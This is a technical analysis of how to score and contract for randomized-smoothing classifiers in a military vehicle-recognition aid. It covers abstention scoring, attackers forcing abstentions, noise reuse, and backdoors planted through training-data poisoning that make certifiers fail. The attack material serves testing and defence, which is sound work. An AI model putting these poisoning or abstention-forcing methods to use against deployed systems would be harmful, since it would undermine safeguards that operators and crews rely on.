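| Accuracy among answered inputs | 73.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Cost if c = 0.1 | 24.2 | 28.4 | 30.1 |
| Cost if c = 1 | 35 | 32 | 31 |

In the original, the appendix text gives 4% abstentions for 10,000 copies, but the table beside it and the main text both give 1%.

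Going from 100 copies to 10,000 removes 11 abstentions per 100 images. Four of those images get a correct label and seven get a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues noticed that most of the abstentions at 100 copies fell on images that the ideal smoothed classifier gets wrong. To check this, they used the most common label among 100,000 copies as a stand-in for the ideal classifier's answer. At every setting, the share of answers that disagreed with it rounded to zero. The wrong labels therefore came from the network's mistakes rather than unlucky noise.

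**Rule 1 counts abstentions as failures.** With 10,000 copies, the score is higher, at 69% against 65%. The rule is simple, and a seller can't improve the score by refusing hard images. It also suits certificates. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use smoothing to limit what a released label reveals about the input. They argue that any test of certified radii must report abstentions, because an image that fails the confidence requirement has no valid radius, and leaving it out would overstate the guarantee. If aid A's seller left out its 40 CERTIFY abstentions, its certified accuracy would rise from 86% to 93%, although it would still have certificates for only 430 of the 500 images.

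Rule 1 works less well for the fielded aid's answers. A wrong label lowers the score no more than an abstention does, so the seller can maximize the score by switching abstention off and always returning the leading label. On the ImageNet results with 100 copies, that would raise the score from 65% to about 69% and the share of wrong labels from 23% to about 31%. Certified accuracy doesn't create this incentive, because a forced label still fails without a large enough radius.

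**Rule 2** leaves abstentions out of the score. Under this rule, 100 copies score higher, at about 74% against 70%. A crew wants to know how far to trust a label once it appears, and this score comes close to measuring that. *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool* (Kerns, 2007), a master's thesis at the US Air Force's graduate school, similarly distinguishes between programmers, who want to know how often the system labels a hostile vehicle hostile, and operators, who want to know how often a vehicle with that label really is hostile.

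Kerns warns that the operator's figure depends heavily on how common each kind of target is. Suppose an aid labels 90% of hostile vehicles and 5% of the others as hostile. If half the vehicles in the test are hostile, 95% of its "hostile" labels are correct. If only a tenth of the vehicles in the field are hostile, the share falls to 67%.

A seller can also raise a rule 2 score by having the aid answer fewer images. An aid that answers only the 50 easiest of 500 images, and gets them all right, scores 100%. The seller can cause more abstentions by cutting the number of copies from 100 to 20, which also saves computing time. When only two labels receive votes, the leader then needs 18 of the 20, so the aid abstains on all but the most lopsided votes. A buyer who uses accuracy among answered inputs therefore also needs to limit abstentions.

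Rule 3 sets separate caps on errors and abstentions. The buyer can base the abstention cap on how many inputs reviewers can handle, and the error cap on the harm mistaken labels would cause. If the caps are 25% wrong and 15% abstained, only the 100-copy version of the ImageNet classifier passes. If they are 30% wrong and 5% abstained, only the other two versions pass.

No version meets caps of 25% and 5%, because the smoothed classifier itself is wrong on about 30% of the images. The seller would need a better network. A buyer who sets both caps without trial data may receive no acceptable bids. Caps also give a seller no credit for doing better than required, so they are more useful for deciding whether to accept an aid than for ranking bids.

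**Rule 4** adds a penalty c for each abstention, so the ranking depends on c. The total penalty is 23 + 12c with 100 copies and 30 + c with 10,000 copies, and the two are equal when c is 7/11, or about 0.64. The 100-copy version has the lowest total when c is below about 0.63, the 1,000-copy version when c is between about 0.63 and 0.67, and the 10,000-copy version when c is higher.

The switching point equals the error rate on the extra answers, 7 out of 11. This matches Chow's rule, a classical result in pattern recognition that a classifier should abstain whenever the chance that its best label is wrong exceeds c. PREDICT does not follow this rule. It abstains when the vote is too close to decide with the number of copies used, even if the leading label is probably right, and it answers when a wrong label wins clearly.

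A seller who knows c can get closer to Chow's rule by using images with known labels to measure how often the leading label is wrong at each vote split. The seller then sets the aid to abstain wherever that error rate is above c. The statistical guarantee still holds as long as the aid also abstains wherever PREDICT would.

### Where the price of an abstention comes from

The fallback determines c. If a reviewer handles every abstention, mislabels 10% of them and causes no harmful delay, then an abstention counts as a tenth of an error. With that weighting, the ImageNet classifier does better with 100 copies, and takes 0.15 seconds per image instead of 15. In the warning role, an abstention on a friendly vehicle can do nearly as much harm as a wrong "hostile" label, which favours more copies if the crew has time for them.

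The figure of 0.64 should not go into a contract for a vehicle classifier. Rounding in the published table alone means the true switching point could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.73. The figure also comes from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, while the vehicle classifier has three. With fewer categories, the extra answers may be right more often.

Results from Jin and colleagues suggest this. They smoothed a classifier that labels health records as high-risk or not. At their highest noise level, increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced abstentions from 8.1% to 3.6% and raised accuracy from 82.0% to 84.2%. If their accuracy figure counts abstentions as failures, which would explain why it rose, about half the extra answers were correct. The switching point would then be about 0.5.

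A buyer can calculate the figure for a particular aid by running it on the same images with two different numbers of copies, then dividing the increase in wrong labels by the fall in abstentions. If the result is above c, the extra copies do more harm than good.

### What a gap in abstention rates can mean

A large difference in certified accuracy may come from abstentions, wrong labels or small radii. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, found different mixes of these causes in three network traffic datasets. Li used language models to classify traffic as normal or as one of several types of attack, and compared adding noise to every feature with adding it only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes. The table shows three of the six combinations of model and dataset, at σ = 0.25 and a required radius of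 0.05. The last column shows what remains after subtracting certified answers and abstentions.

| Dataset and model | Noise added to | Certified accuracy | Abstained | Wrong or radius too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, Llama 3 | Attacker's features | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Llama 3 | All features | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| HIKARI-2021, Llama 3 | Attacker's features | 82% | 3% | 15% |
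| HIKARI-2021, Llama 3 | All features | 33% | 15% | 52% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen 3 | Attacker's features | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen 3 | All features | 9% | 27% | 64% |

On the first dataset, abstentions differ by 60 points, which accounts for most of the 72-point difference in certified accuracy. On the second, abstentions differ by only 12 points but certified accuracy differs by about 49, so most of the loss comes from wrong labels and small radii.

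On the third dataset, the two versions score almost the same under rule 1, 10% and 9%. With abstentions left out, the first scores 25% and the second 12%. The first version abstains more than twice as often, and whether that makes it better or worse depends on the fallback. On the first dataset, the choice of rule doesn't change the ranking, because noise on all features produced both more abstentions and more of the other failures.

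Li had trained the network with noise on the attacker's features only, and the study attributes the large gap mainly to testing it with noise on all features. Against a network trained with noise on all features, the advantage on CIC-IDS-2018 shrank to between 4 and 19 points. A tester who sees far more abstentions than the seller reported should therefore check whether the test noise matches the training noise before concluding that the network is at fault.

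The number of copies also affects how many samples end in abstention. Li used only 200 copies per sample because each one requires a run of a large language model. With 200 copies, a label needs 123 votes (61.5%) to avoid an abstention, and some of the samples that fell short might have passed with more copies.

### When "unknown" is the right answer

Target-recognition engineers dealt with missing answers long before randomized smoothing. In a thesis, Kerns compared five algorithms on 3,893 test runs. Two were "forced" to always return an item from a library of known targets. The other three could return "Unknown" if their scores fell below set thresholds. The library held four targets, labeled with tank and vehicle names such as T-72 and Bradley, and an entry for clutter such as trees and animals. The tests also included eleven "confusers", objects that were not in the library but could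 be mistaken for a target.

Kerns counted "Unknown" as a misidentification if the object was a real target and as an acceptable answer if it was a confuser. The forced algorithms could return "clutter" for a confuser, and the thesis notes that without this option they would be at a disadvantage wherever clutter is common.

A buyer can use this scoring by adding images of wrecks, sheds and decoys to the test. None of the aid's three labels fits a shed, so the aid should abstain on it. Abstaining can't count toward certified accuracy, which requires a correct label and a radius, so the tester has to score these images separately.

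However, a smoothed classifier's abstention is a poor substitute for "Unknown". A shed may look enough like a lorry to win a clear vote for "civilian". Even if the vote is close enough that the aid correctly abstains at 100 copies, the same margin may be decisive at 10,000, and the aid would then mislabel the shed. A seller who wants the aid to reject such objects reliably should train the base classifier with a fourth label, "none of these", which can be certified in the same way as the other three.

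### Counting by class

The harm from an abstention depends on the vehicle's class and the aid's role. Abstaining on a hostile vehicle matters most when the aid nominates targets, while abstaining on a friendly or civilian one matters most when the aid warns the crew. No single value of c fits every class, so the buyer needs a separate count and, under rule 4, a separate value of c for each.

An overall score can also hide poor results in a small class. Suppose the 500 test images show 200 hostile, 200 friendly and 100 civilian vehicles. An aid could reach 430 passes with 190 hostile, 186 friendly and 54 civilian vehicles. Its certified accuracy would be 86% overall but 54% for civilian vehicles.

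Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*. They trained smoothed classifiers to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, and weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Most of the lesions were benign. A classifier trained with SmoothMix had an overall accuracy of 83.1% but found only 0.8% of the malignant lesions. Their own training method, designed for errors of unequal weight, had an overall accuracy of 83.2% and found 41.3% of them. A buyer who compared only overall accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

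Their results on CIFAR-10 show a similar gap in certificates. They treated mistakes in one category as costly, choosing it from those that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong. With ordinary noise training at σ = 0.5, the classifier earned a certificate of more than 0.5 on 22.3% of images in that category. Cohen and colleagues measured 43% certified accuracy across all categories at the same noise level and radius, with a somewhat larger network. The cost-sensitive training method raised the figure for the costly category to 54.8%. Overall accuracy, which is not directly comparable because it does not require any particular radius, rose slightly from 65.4% to 67.5%.

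Xin and colleagues also changed the certificate itself. An ordinary certificate rules out every change of label. If the buyer mainly fears that a small change will turn "civilian" into "hostile", a switch from "civilian" to "friendly" matters much less. Their cost-sensitive radius covers only the labels that the buyer lists as costly for each true class:

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(leader's share) − Φ⁻¹(largest share among the costly labels)).

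The procedure uses a lower bound for the leader's share and an upper bound for each costly label's share. It divides the failure probability α among these bounds, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most α. It computes both a radius from these bounds and the ordinary radius, returns the larger, and abstains only if neither is above zero.

Suppose a classifier labels 100,000 noisy copies of a bus image, 90,000 as "civilian", 9,900 as "friendly" and 100 as "hostile". At σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the ordinary radius is 0.32, so the image fails the requirement of 0.5. If "hostile" is the only label that counts as a harmful error, the cost-sensitive radius is 0.53 and the image passes. The cost-sensitive method can also replace an abstention with a certificate. If the votes are 45% civilian, 40% friendly and 15% hostile, CERTIFY abstains because no label has a majority, but the cost-sensitive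 radius is about 0.11.

The buyer gives up some protection in return, because a small change may still turn "civilian" into "friendly". The list of labels that count as serious errors also depends on the vehicle's true class, which the tester knows but the crew doesn't. Cost-sensitive certificates can therefore help score an acceptance test, but the fielded aid could not compute the right one for a vehicle it hasn't identified.

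## Abstentions that an opponent can force

Near the edge of a certified radius, the fielded aid may abstain even though the smoothed classifier's label can't change. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this to make PREDICT abstain at a high rate. An abstention rate measured on ordinary test images doesn't show how many more abstentions an opponent could force.

### How quickly the answers disappear

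The weakest image that would still pass the hypothetical contract shows a hostile vehicle and has a certified radius of exactly 0.5 at σ = 0.25, so the lower bound on its "hostile" share is 97.7%. The table shows how far a change of each size could reduce that share in the worst case, and how often the fielded aid would then still answer "hostile" at α = 0.001.

| Size of change | Lowest possible share | Answers with 100 copies | Answers with 1,000 copies |
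|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 78.8% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.35 | 72.6% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.40 | 65.5% | 42% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 57.9% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With 100 copies, the aid answers almost every time when the change is 0.30 and almost never when it is 0.45. The attacker can make it abstain without bringing the vote to a tie.

These are worst-case figures, and a neural network may lose votes more slowly. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothed ImageNet classifiers against three attacks that used only the returned label. The attacks needed changes at least 30 times the certified radius to alter the label. However, they were designed to produce a wrong label, which takes a larger change than producing an abstention, and an attacker with a copy of the network could succeed with smaller changes.

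### The answering radius

Cohen and colleagues suggest that anyone worried about forced abstentions could prove a different radius, inside which the top label keeps a lead of some set margin, but they don't derive it. The derivation below does not come from a published paper, but it needs only one published result. Salman and colleagues proved a Lipschitz property: if Φ⁻¹ converts a vote share into standard deviations, a change of size ‖δ‖ to the input moves the converted share by at most ‖δ‖/σ.

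1. Let p be CERTIFY's lower bound on the top label's share. After a change δ, the new share s satisfies Φ⁻¹(s) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ.
2. Let q be the share at which PREDICT, with the number of copies used in the field, returns the top label with 99% probability.
3. The aid therefore answers at least 99% of the time as long as s is at least q. That is certain whenever ‖δ‖ is no larger than

σ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) ).

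This is the answering radius. It equals the ordinary certified radius minus σΦ⁻¹(q), so the two would be equal if q were one half.

To find q, a tester looks up the smallest number of votes k that passes PREDICT's test, which is 67 out of 100. Then q is the share at which k or more votes occur 99% of the time, which is the 99% quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. This assumes all other votes go to a single rival. If they are split, PREDICT can answer with fewer than k votes, so the guarantee still holds.

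The table gives results for the same image, which has a certified radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The last column shows the certified radius an image would need to have an answering radius of 0.5.

| Copies used in the field | Votes needed | q | Answering radius | Certified radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 76.7% | 0.318 | 0.682 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 58.9% | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 52.8% | 0.482 | 0.518 |

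With 100 copies, the aid loses more than a third of the radius. This loss of 0.182 is the same for every image because it depends only on σ, α, the number of copies and the chosen 99% chance of an answer. An image with a certified radius below 0.182 has no answering radius, so PREDICT might abstain more than 1% of the time even on the untouched image. Accepting a 90% chance would raise the answering radius only from 0.318 to about 0.35. Using more copies helps far more, but 10,000 copies take about 15 seconds on the hardware that Cohen and colleagues used. Salman and colleagues found that accuracy under attack rose with the number of copies because PREDICT abstained less.

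The closest published precedent is *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020). It certifies a radius within which a classifier's average confidence score stays above a chosen threshold. Its basic bound gives the same formula when each score is a vote of 0 or 1 and the threshold is q. The paper also uses the spread of the scores to get larger radii, but this doesn't help with votes of 0 and 1, because their average already determines their spread.

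Maho and colleagues make a similar calculation from the attacker's side, for a classifier that takes a plain majority vote and never abstains. An attacker who wants a wrong label most of the time has to go some distance past the point where the vote is tied. The same is true of PREDICT. With 100 copies and the worst-case base classifier, an attacker would need a change of 0.682, which is 0.182 past the tie, to get a wrong label 99% of the time. Abstentions become common between 0.318, which is the same distance before the tie, and 0.682. Using fewer copies widens this range in both directions, which makes it harder for an opponent to cause a wrong label and easier to make the aid abstain.

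For an answering radius, CERTIFY's lower bound p may be wrong with probability α, and even when it is right, the aid may abstain on up to 1% of its attempts. At 600 images an hour, that could mean six abstentions every hour.

The 99% also depends on fresh noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states that, for its own smoothing method, the system must draw new noise for each query and the attacker must not know that noise when choosing the change. A seller may want to reuse one set of noise samples so that the aid gives the same answer every time. An attacker who obtained that set could then search for a small change that works against those samples, and the 99% would no longer apply.

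### What forced abstentions do to the fallback

An attacker may gain more from overloading the fallback than from any single abstention. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) studied systems that try to certify each input as it arrives and pass it to a fallback if certification fails. Some fallbacks sacrifice integrity by giving a worse answer, for instance from a simpler classifier. Others sacrifice availability because the system gives no answer or takes longer, for instance when a person has to review the input.

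Lorenz and colleagues give a formula for each, in which a is the abstention rate:

average usefulness = (1 − a) × usefulness of the model + a × usefulness of the fallback

average cost = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

Suppose the vehicle aid is right on 95% of the images it answers, and a simpler classifier is right on 70% of the rest. At a 10% abstention rate, the combination is right 92.5% of the time. If an opponent raises the abstention rate to 80%, accuracy falls to 75%. These figures assume that the fallback is as accurate under attack as it is otherwise, which is optimistic because the fallback is undefended and the same opponent can also fool it.

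If the fallback is a person who takes 30 seconds per image, the average review time across all images rises from about 3 seconds to about 24. At 600 images an hour, that is four hours of review for every hour of operation, and one reviewer could handle only 20% of the images.

The same can happen when the fallback is a computer. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a check that approves most easy images with a single run of the network, followed by a full smoothing certificate for the images it rejects. On ImageNet images, this arrangement took an average of 779 runs per image, compared with 1,950 for the full certificate alone. An opponent who made the check reject every image would eliminate this reduction.

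Lorenz and colleagues also showed that someone can plant the weakness before delivery. They tampered with training to produce networks that behaved normally until a small white patch appeared in the corner of an image, after which the certifier failed on most inputs. The abstract says that poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. In the detailed results, however, the 95-point drop comes from an attacker who controlled the training procedure, while poisoning 1% of the data reduced the share by up to about 85 points. Both experiments used handwritten digits. On German traffic signs, poisoning lowered the share by up to 46 points.

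On images without the patch, the certified share fell by no more than 8 points, and often by less than one. These networks would probably have passed an acceptance test on ordinary images. Three existing methods for finding or removing backdoors also failed. The best of them raised the certified share on patched digits from 16% to 38%, while the share on ordinary digits after the same treatment was 91%.

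These experiments used deterministic certifiers, which calculate limits on a network's outputs layer by layer. Lorenz and colleagues think similar backdoors would probably work against randomized smoothing, but they didn't test this, so the 95 points shouldn't appear in a risk estimate for a smoothed aid. The two cost formulas still apply, because they depend only on how often the system abstains. An attacker may not need a backdoor against a smoothed classifier, since a small change to the input at run time can be enough to make the vote inconclusive.

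An answering radius offers little protection against a backdoor. A white patch of 4 × 4 pixels on a black background has an L2 size of 4, eight times the radius in the hypothetical contract. The buyer has to guard against backdoors by controlling who handles the training data and the network.

### When an abstention under attack is a success

Other researchers count an abstention on a manipulated image as a success for the defence. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argue that a classifier under attack doesn't have to be correct as long as it detects that its prediction is uncertain. A medical system could request more tests, and a self-driving car could stop or hand over to the driver.

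They therefore count abstentions differently in two scores. Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier mislabels or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of images that an attacker can alter so that the classifier gives a wrong label and doesn't abstain. A designer minimises natural error plus λ times adversarial error, and picks a large λ if mistakes under attack are much worse than abstentions on ordinary images.

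Their simplest method takes a classifier trained on adversarial examples and makes it abstain on any image within a set distance of a boundary between labels. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Abstention distance (levels) | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
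| 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

The widest abstention zone reduces errors under attack by more than three quarters, but the classifier then answers only about half of the ordinary images. Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a network to learn when to abstain. One version labelled 54.3% of ordinary images correctly and mislabelled 0.4%, but under attack it mislabelled 13.9%.

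The table omits forced abstentions because this scoring doesn't count them as errors, but there would probably be many. An attacker who can move an image 8 levels towards a boundary can force an abstention on images up to 16 levels from the boundary if the abstention zone is 8 levels wide. Widening the zone prevents wrong labels but also lets the attacker force abstentions on more images.

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that the trade-off between natural error and adversarial error is unavoidable for a classifier with two labels and fixed boundaries between them. Enlarging the abstention zone anywhere raises natural error and lowers adversarial error, because some ordinary images that were labelled correctly become natural errors, while some altered images that were labelled wrongly stop being adversarial errors. The same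 pattern appeared in the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, which have ten labels.

The result depends on not penalising abstentions under attack. Al Makdah and colleagues argue that an abstention avoids the mistake the attacker wanted, but they acknowledge that other definitions are possible. If forced abstentions counted as errors too, a larger abstention zone could never improve either score, and a classifier that always answered would be best. A buyer therefore needs to decide how harmful a forced abstention would be before using the theorem to justify a cautious aid.

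For a targeting aid, the cost depends on its role and on whose vehicle the opponent has altered.

| Altered vehicle | Aid that nominates targets | Aid that warns the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | The vehicle stays off the target list, as the opponent wanted | The crew loses nothing, because no warning was due |
| Friendly or civilian | The vehicle stays off the target list, which is the right result | The warning never appears, and the attack may go ahead |

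An opponent has the easiest access to its own vehicles. If an aid nominates targets, an opponent can hide a tank by forcing the aid to abstain, which works almost as well as getting the tank labelled civilian, unless a reviewer catches it. Laidlaw and Feizi's view fits the opposite case, where someone alters a bus so that the aid will call it hostile, and an abstention prevents the false nomination. For a warning aid, an abstention on an altered bus is a success only if it triggers a caution or stops the weapon.

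Their view also assumes that the fallback has enough time to handle each abstention. A doctor can order another test for one suspicious scan, and a border gate can refuse one traveller. If an opponent can alter most of the sensor's input, even harmless abstentions accumulate until the reviewers can't keep up. The availability problem that Lorenz and colleagues describe then matters more.

### What a buyer can require

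Lorenz and colleagues say that a worst-case guarantee on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain would greatly reduce the damage. An answering radius provides such a guarantee for small changes to the image. The buyer can require a minimum share of test images to have the correct label and an answering radius of at least a stated size. The requirement must also state the number of noisy copies used in the field, PREDICT's α and the chance of an answer, because the radius has no meaning without them.

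The tester needs no extra computing. Since the answering radius is the certified radius minus a constant, the score is the certified accuracy at a larger radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues reported that a smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 56% at a radius of 0.14 and 48% at 0.5. With 100 copies in the field, the constant at that noise level is 0.364, so an answering radius of 0.14 requires a certified radius of just over 0.5. About 56% of the images have a correct label that no change of 0.14 can alter, but only about 48% would reliably still get that label from the fielded aid.

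In the vehicle contract, the buyer could ask for an answering radius of 0.5 instead of a certified radius of 0.5. With 100 copies, each image would then need about 99.7% of the votes in the CERTIFY run, up from 98%. The seller could make this requirement easier to meet by using 1,000 copies in the field, if the crew can wait a second or two for an answer. Or the buyer could keep the certified radius at 0.5 and add an answering radius of 0.3. Any image that meets the first requirement would automatically meet the second, even with 100 copies.

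The buyer can also require an abstention rate measured under attack. The tester alters each image within a stated limit, runs the deployed aid on it with fresh noise, and records whether the aid gives the right label, gives the wrong label or abstains. The tester may first need to modify the attack software. Laidlaw and Feizi, for example, built six attacks that search for alterations that make the classifier answer wrongly without abstaining, so a tester who used them unmodified would count a forced abstention as a failed attack.

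The attack that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed classifiers is a better starting point. It averages the network's probability for the true label over many noisy copies of the input, then searches for the change to the input that lowers this average the most. An earlier attack averaged the network's loss instead, and Cohen and colleagues found it ineffective. Salman and colleagues used up to 128 noisy copies at each step and saw little benefit from more. Lowering the true label's average probability tends to bring the vote closer to a tie, so the tester only has to count abstentions as successes for the attacker.

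Together, the two requirements give an upper and a lower bound on the worst case. Suppose 400 of the 500 vehicle images have the correct label and an answering radius of at least 0.25. Apart from the small chances of error built into the radius, an attack of that size can prevent a correct answer on at most 100 images, or 20%. If the tester's best attack causes 45 abstentions and 15 wrong labels, which is 12% of the images, the worst case lies between 12% and 20%. If the two figures were 2% and 60%, the buyer would know very little, and a stronger attack or more copies would be worth paying for.

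The tester should also measure abstentions with netting, paint and stickers on real vehicles. These changes usually exceed any radius that smoothing can certify, so the measured rate is the only evidence the buyer will have. An opponent may find a more effective pattern, so this rate is only a lower limit on the abstention rate an opponent can force.

A limit on abstentions under attack needs a matching limit on wrong labels, or the seller could meet it by making the aid label doubtful images instead of abstaining. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar pair as a training goal, minimizing the error rate among images answered under attack while requiring the classifier to answer a set share of them. According to the paper, training on adversarial examples can raise accuracy under attack but make the classifier worse at identifying which of its answers are doubtful. A seller's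 figure for accuracy under attack therefore can't replace either limit.

The buyer can also use the measured rate to decide how much fallback to provide. Lorenz and colleagues advise having a fallback that can handle the system's full load, not only the occasional hard case seen in ordinary testing, but few crews could review all 600 images an hour. If the reviewers can handle 20% of the images and the system abstains on 35% in the attack test, the buyer can pay for more copies, add reviewers, or write a procedure for operating without the aid during an attack.

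## What the confidence level of a certificate promises

The hypothetical contract sets the failure probability α at 0.001, so a seller would probably advertise "99.9% confidence". This α does not imply that 99.9% of the labels are right, that 99.9% of the certificates are true, or that the aid resists 99.9% of attacks, though a reader could take the advertisement to mean any of these.

### What α covers

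A certificate gives a label and a radius, and it is false if the smoothed classifier g returns a different label somewhere inside that radius. This can happen only when the guessed label gets so large a share of the votes on the noise samples that CERTIFY's lower bound exceeds the label's true vote share. Cohen and colleagues proved that the chance of a false certificate is at most α each time CERTIFY runs on an image. Because only the noise is random, this limit holds for every image, including one that an opponent has chosen or altered, as long as the opponent can't predict the noise.

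Cohen and colleagues call an answer correct if it matches the true label and accurate if it matches g's label. Because α limits only inaccurate answers, their ImageNet classifier could mislabel 30% of the images at α = 0.001.

Unfamiliar images cause a similar problem. If the aid processes an image of a type of lorry missing from its training data, α still limits the chance of a false certificate, but g may classify the lorry as a tank with high confidence.

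α also does not cover changes larger than the radius. An opponent who can shift every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by 8 brightness levels out of 255 can make a change with an L2 size of about 12, which is 24 times the required radius. The certificate does not constrain the aid's response to that change at any confidence level.

Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security" if users don't understand these limits, because a buyer who trusts the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. They argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

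### False certificates among those issued

The failure probability α applies to each image that CERTIFY examines, including those on which it abstains. The share of false certificates among those issued can be much larger or smaller than α.

Suppose a tester runs CERTIFY on 10,000 images that should not be certified at the required radius, along with a few that should. At α = 0.001, the tester should expect up to 10 false certificates. If CERTIFY issues 50 certificates in total, one in five could be false, even though the chance of a false certificate on each run was at most 0.1%.

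The next table applies the same calculation to two other tests. An image passes if it gets the correct label and a large enough radius. The first two rows assume that every failure was correct. The second row uses the ImageNet classifier with σ = 1, which passed 12% of 500 images at a radius of 3.

| Test | Images that deserve to fail | Passes | Expected false passes, at most | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
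| 500 vehicle images | 70 | 430 | 0.07 | 0.02% |
| ImageNet, radius 3 | 440 | 60 | 0.44 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 fragile images and a few robust ones | 10,000 | 50 | 10 | 20% |

In the vehicle test, the rate of false passes should be lower than α because most of the images are robust at the required radius. The risk of a false pass rises when a buyer requires a radius that few images can reach.

The figures in the last two columns are upper limits, and real tests should fall far below them. At σ = 0.25, an image needs a true vote share of 97.725% to guarantee a radius of 0.5, and CERTIFY requires about 97,870 votes out of 100,000 before it certifies that radius. An image with a true share just below 97.725% gets that many votes about once in 1,000 runs. At a true share of 97.7% the chance is about 0.015%, and at 97.6% it is well under one in a million. To produce 10 false certificates, nearly all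 of the 10,000 images would need true shares just below 97.725%. Even then, some of the certificates might be true, because a real network can be more robust than the formula guarantees.

PREDICT's guarantee also limits wrong answers as a share of all attempts, including abstentions. If an image's true split between two labels is 50.1–49.9, an aid using 100 copies will abstain more than 999 times in 1,000. When it does answer, it will return the wrong label nearly half the time. This still satisfies α = 0.001, because wrong answers make up less than 0.1% of all attempts.

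### From 430 passes to a claim about the aid

In the running example, 430 of the 500 images passed, so the observed certified accuracy is 86%. A few of those passes may be false. Theorem 6 in Cohen and colleagues' paper gives a formula for turning the observed certified accuracy into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy for the same images.

Let m be the number of test images and Y the number that passed. The tester chooses ρ, the allowed chance that the bound itself is wrong. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise, the true certified accuracy on those m images is at least

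(1/(1 − α)) × ( Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ).

The proof limits how many passes could be false:

1. An image that deserves to fail passes with probability at most α. Even if all 500 deserved to fail, the expected number of false passes would be at most 0.5.
2. The actual number could exceed that average. Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random quantities strays above its mean, allows for another 4.9 images at ρ = 0.001. The square root accounts for 2.6 of these and the last term for 2.3.
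3. Subtracting both allowances from 430 leaves about 424.6. Dividing by 1 − α corrects for having applied α to all 500 images, when only those that deserve to fail can pass falsely. The result is 424.995, so at least 425 images truly deserve their pass.

The bound is therefore 85%, one point below the observed score. Cohen and colleagues made the same correction for 500 ImageNet images with α and ρ both at 0.001, and the corrected and uncorrected curves almost overlapped. The formula is somewhat conservative, since an exact binomial calculation with the same α and ρ gives at least 428 images, or 85.6%.

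Cohen and colleagues note that the bound holds separately at each radius. If a buyer reads off bounds at radii 0.3 and 0.5, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.2%.

The 85% describes only the 500 images in the test. The buyer wants to know how the aid would do on all the images the testers could have drawn, and another 500 might have been easier or harder. If the testers drew the images independently and at random, the Clopper–Pearson method that CERTIFY uses for votes also works for images. With 425 deserved passes out of 500, the 95% lower bound is about 82%.

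| Claim | Certified accuracy | Confidence | Source of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that passed | 86% | None needed | None, because this is a count |
| These 500 images | At least 85% | 99.9% | Noise |
| All images of this kind | At least 82% | 94.9% | Noise and choice of images |

The last confidence level is 94.9% because the 5% and 0.1% chances of error add up.

Allowing for the choice of images lowers the bound by about three points, while allowing for the noise lowers it by about one, even at a much stricter confidence level. A more direct calculation makes the difference clearer. If a share π of all images should pass, a randomly chosen image passes with probability at most π + α(1 − π). With 430 of 500 images passing, the 95% lower bound on the pass rate is 83.2%. Solving for π lowers this by only about 0.02 points, so the bound on the true certified accuracy is still 83.2%.

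A buyer who wants a tighter result should therefore pay for more images before asking for a smaller α. With 2,000 images and the same 86% score, the bound rises to about 84.7%. Cutting α to one in a million instead, with the same number of passes, would raise the bound by only 0.02 points.

Repeated photographs of the same vehicle add less information than photographs of different vehicles. If the 500 images showed 50 vehicles ten times each, and all ten views of a vehicle passed or failed together, the bound would be about 75%.

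### When every certificate must hold

A buyer might want the stronger assurance that the test produced no false certificates. The union bound adds up the separate chances of failure, giving 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, so the buyer can be only 50% confident that every certificate is true. If the noise samples for different images are independent, the confidence rises to 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

Allowing for a few false certificates raises the confidence quickly.

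| False certificates among 500 images | Confidence, at least |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| At most 1 | 91% |
| At most 2 | 98.6% |
| At most 3 | 99.8% |
| At most 4 | 99.98% |

The same test can support a certified accuracy of 85% with 99.9% confidence but offer little assurance that all its certificates are true, because one or two false certificates make little difference to a score over hundreds of images. A buyer who needs every certificate to hold must set a smaller α for each image.

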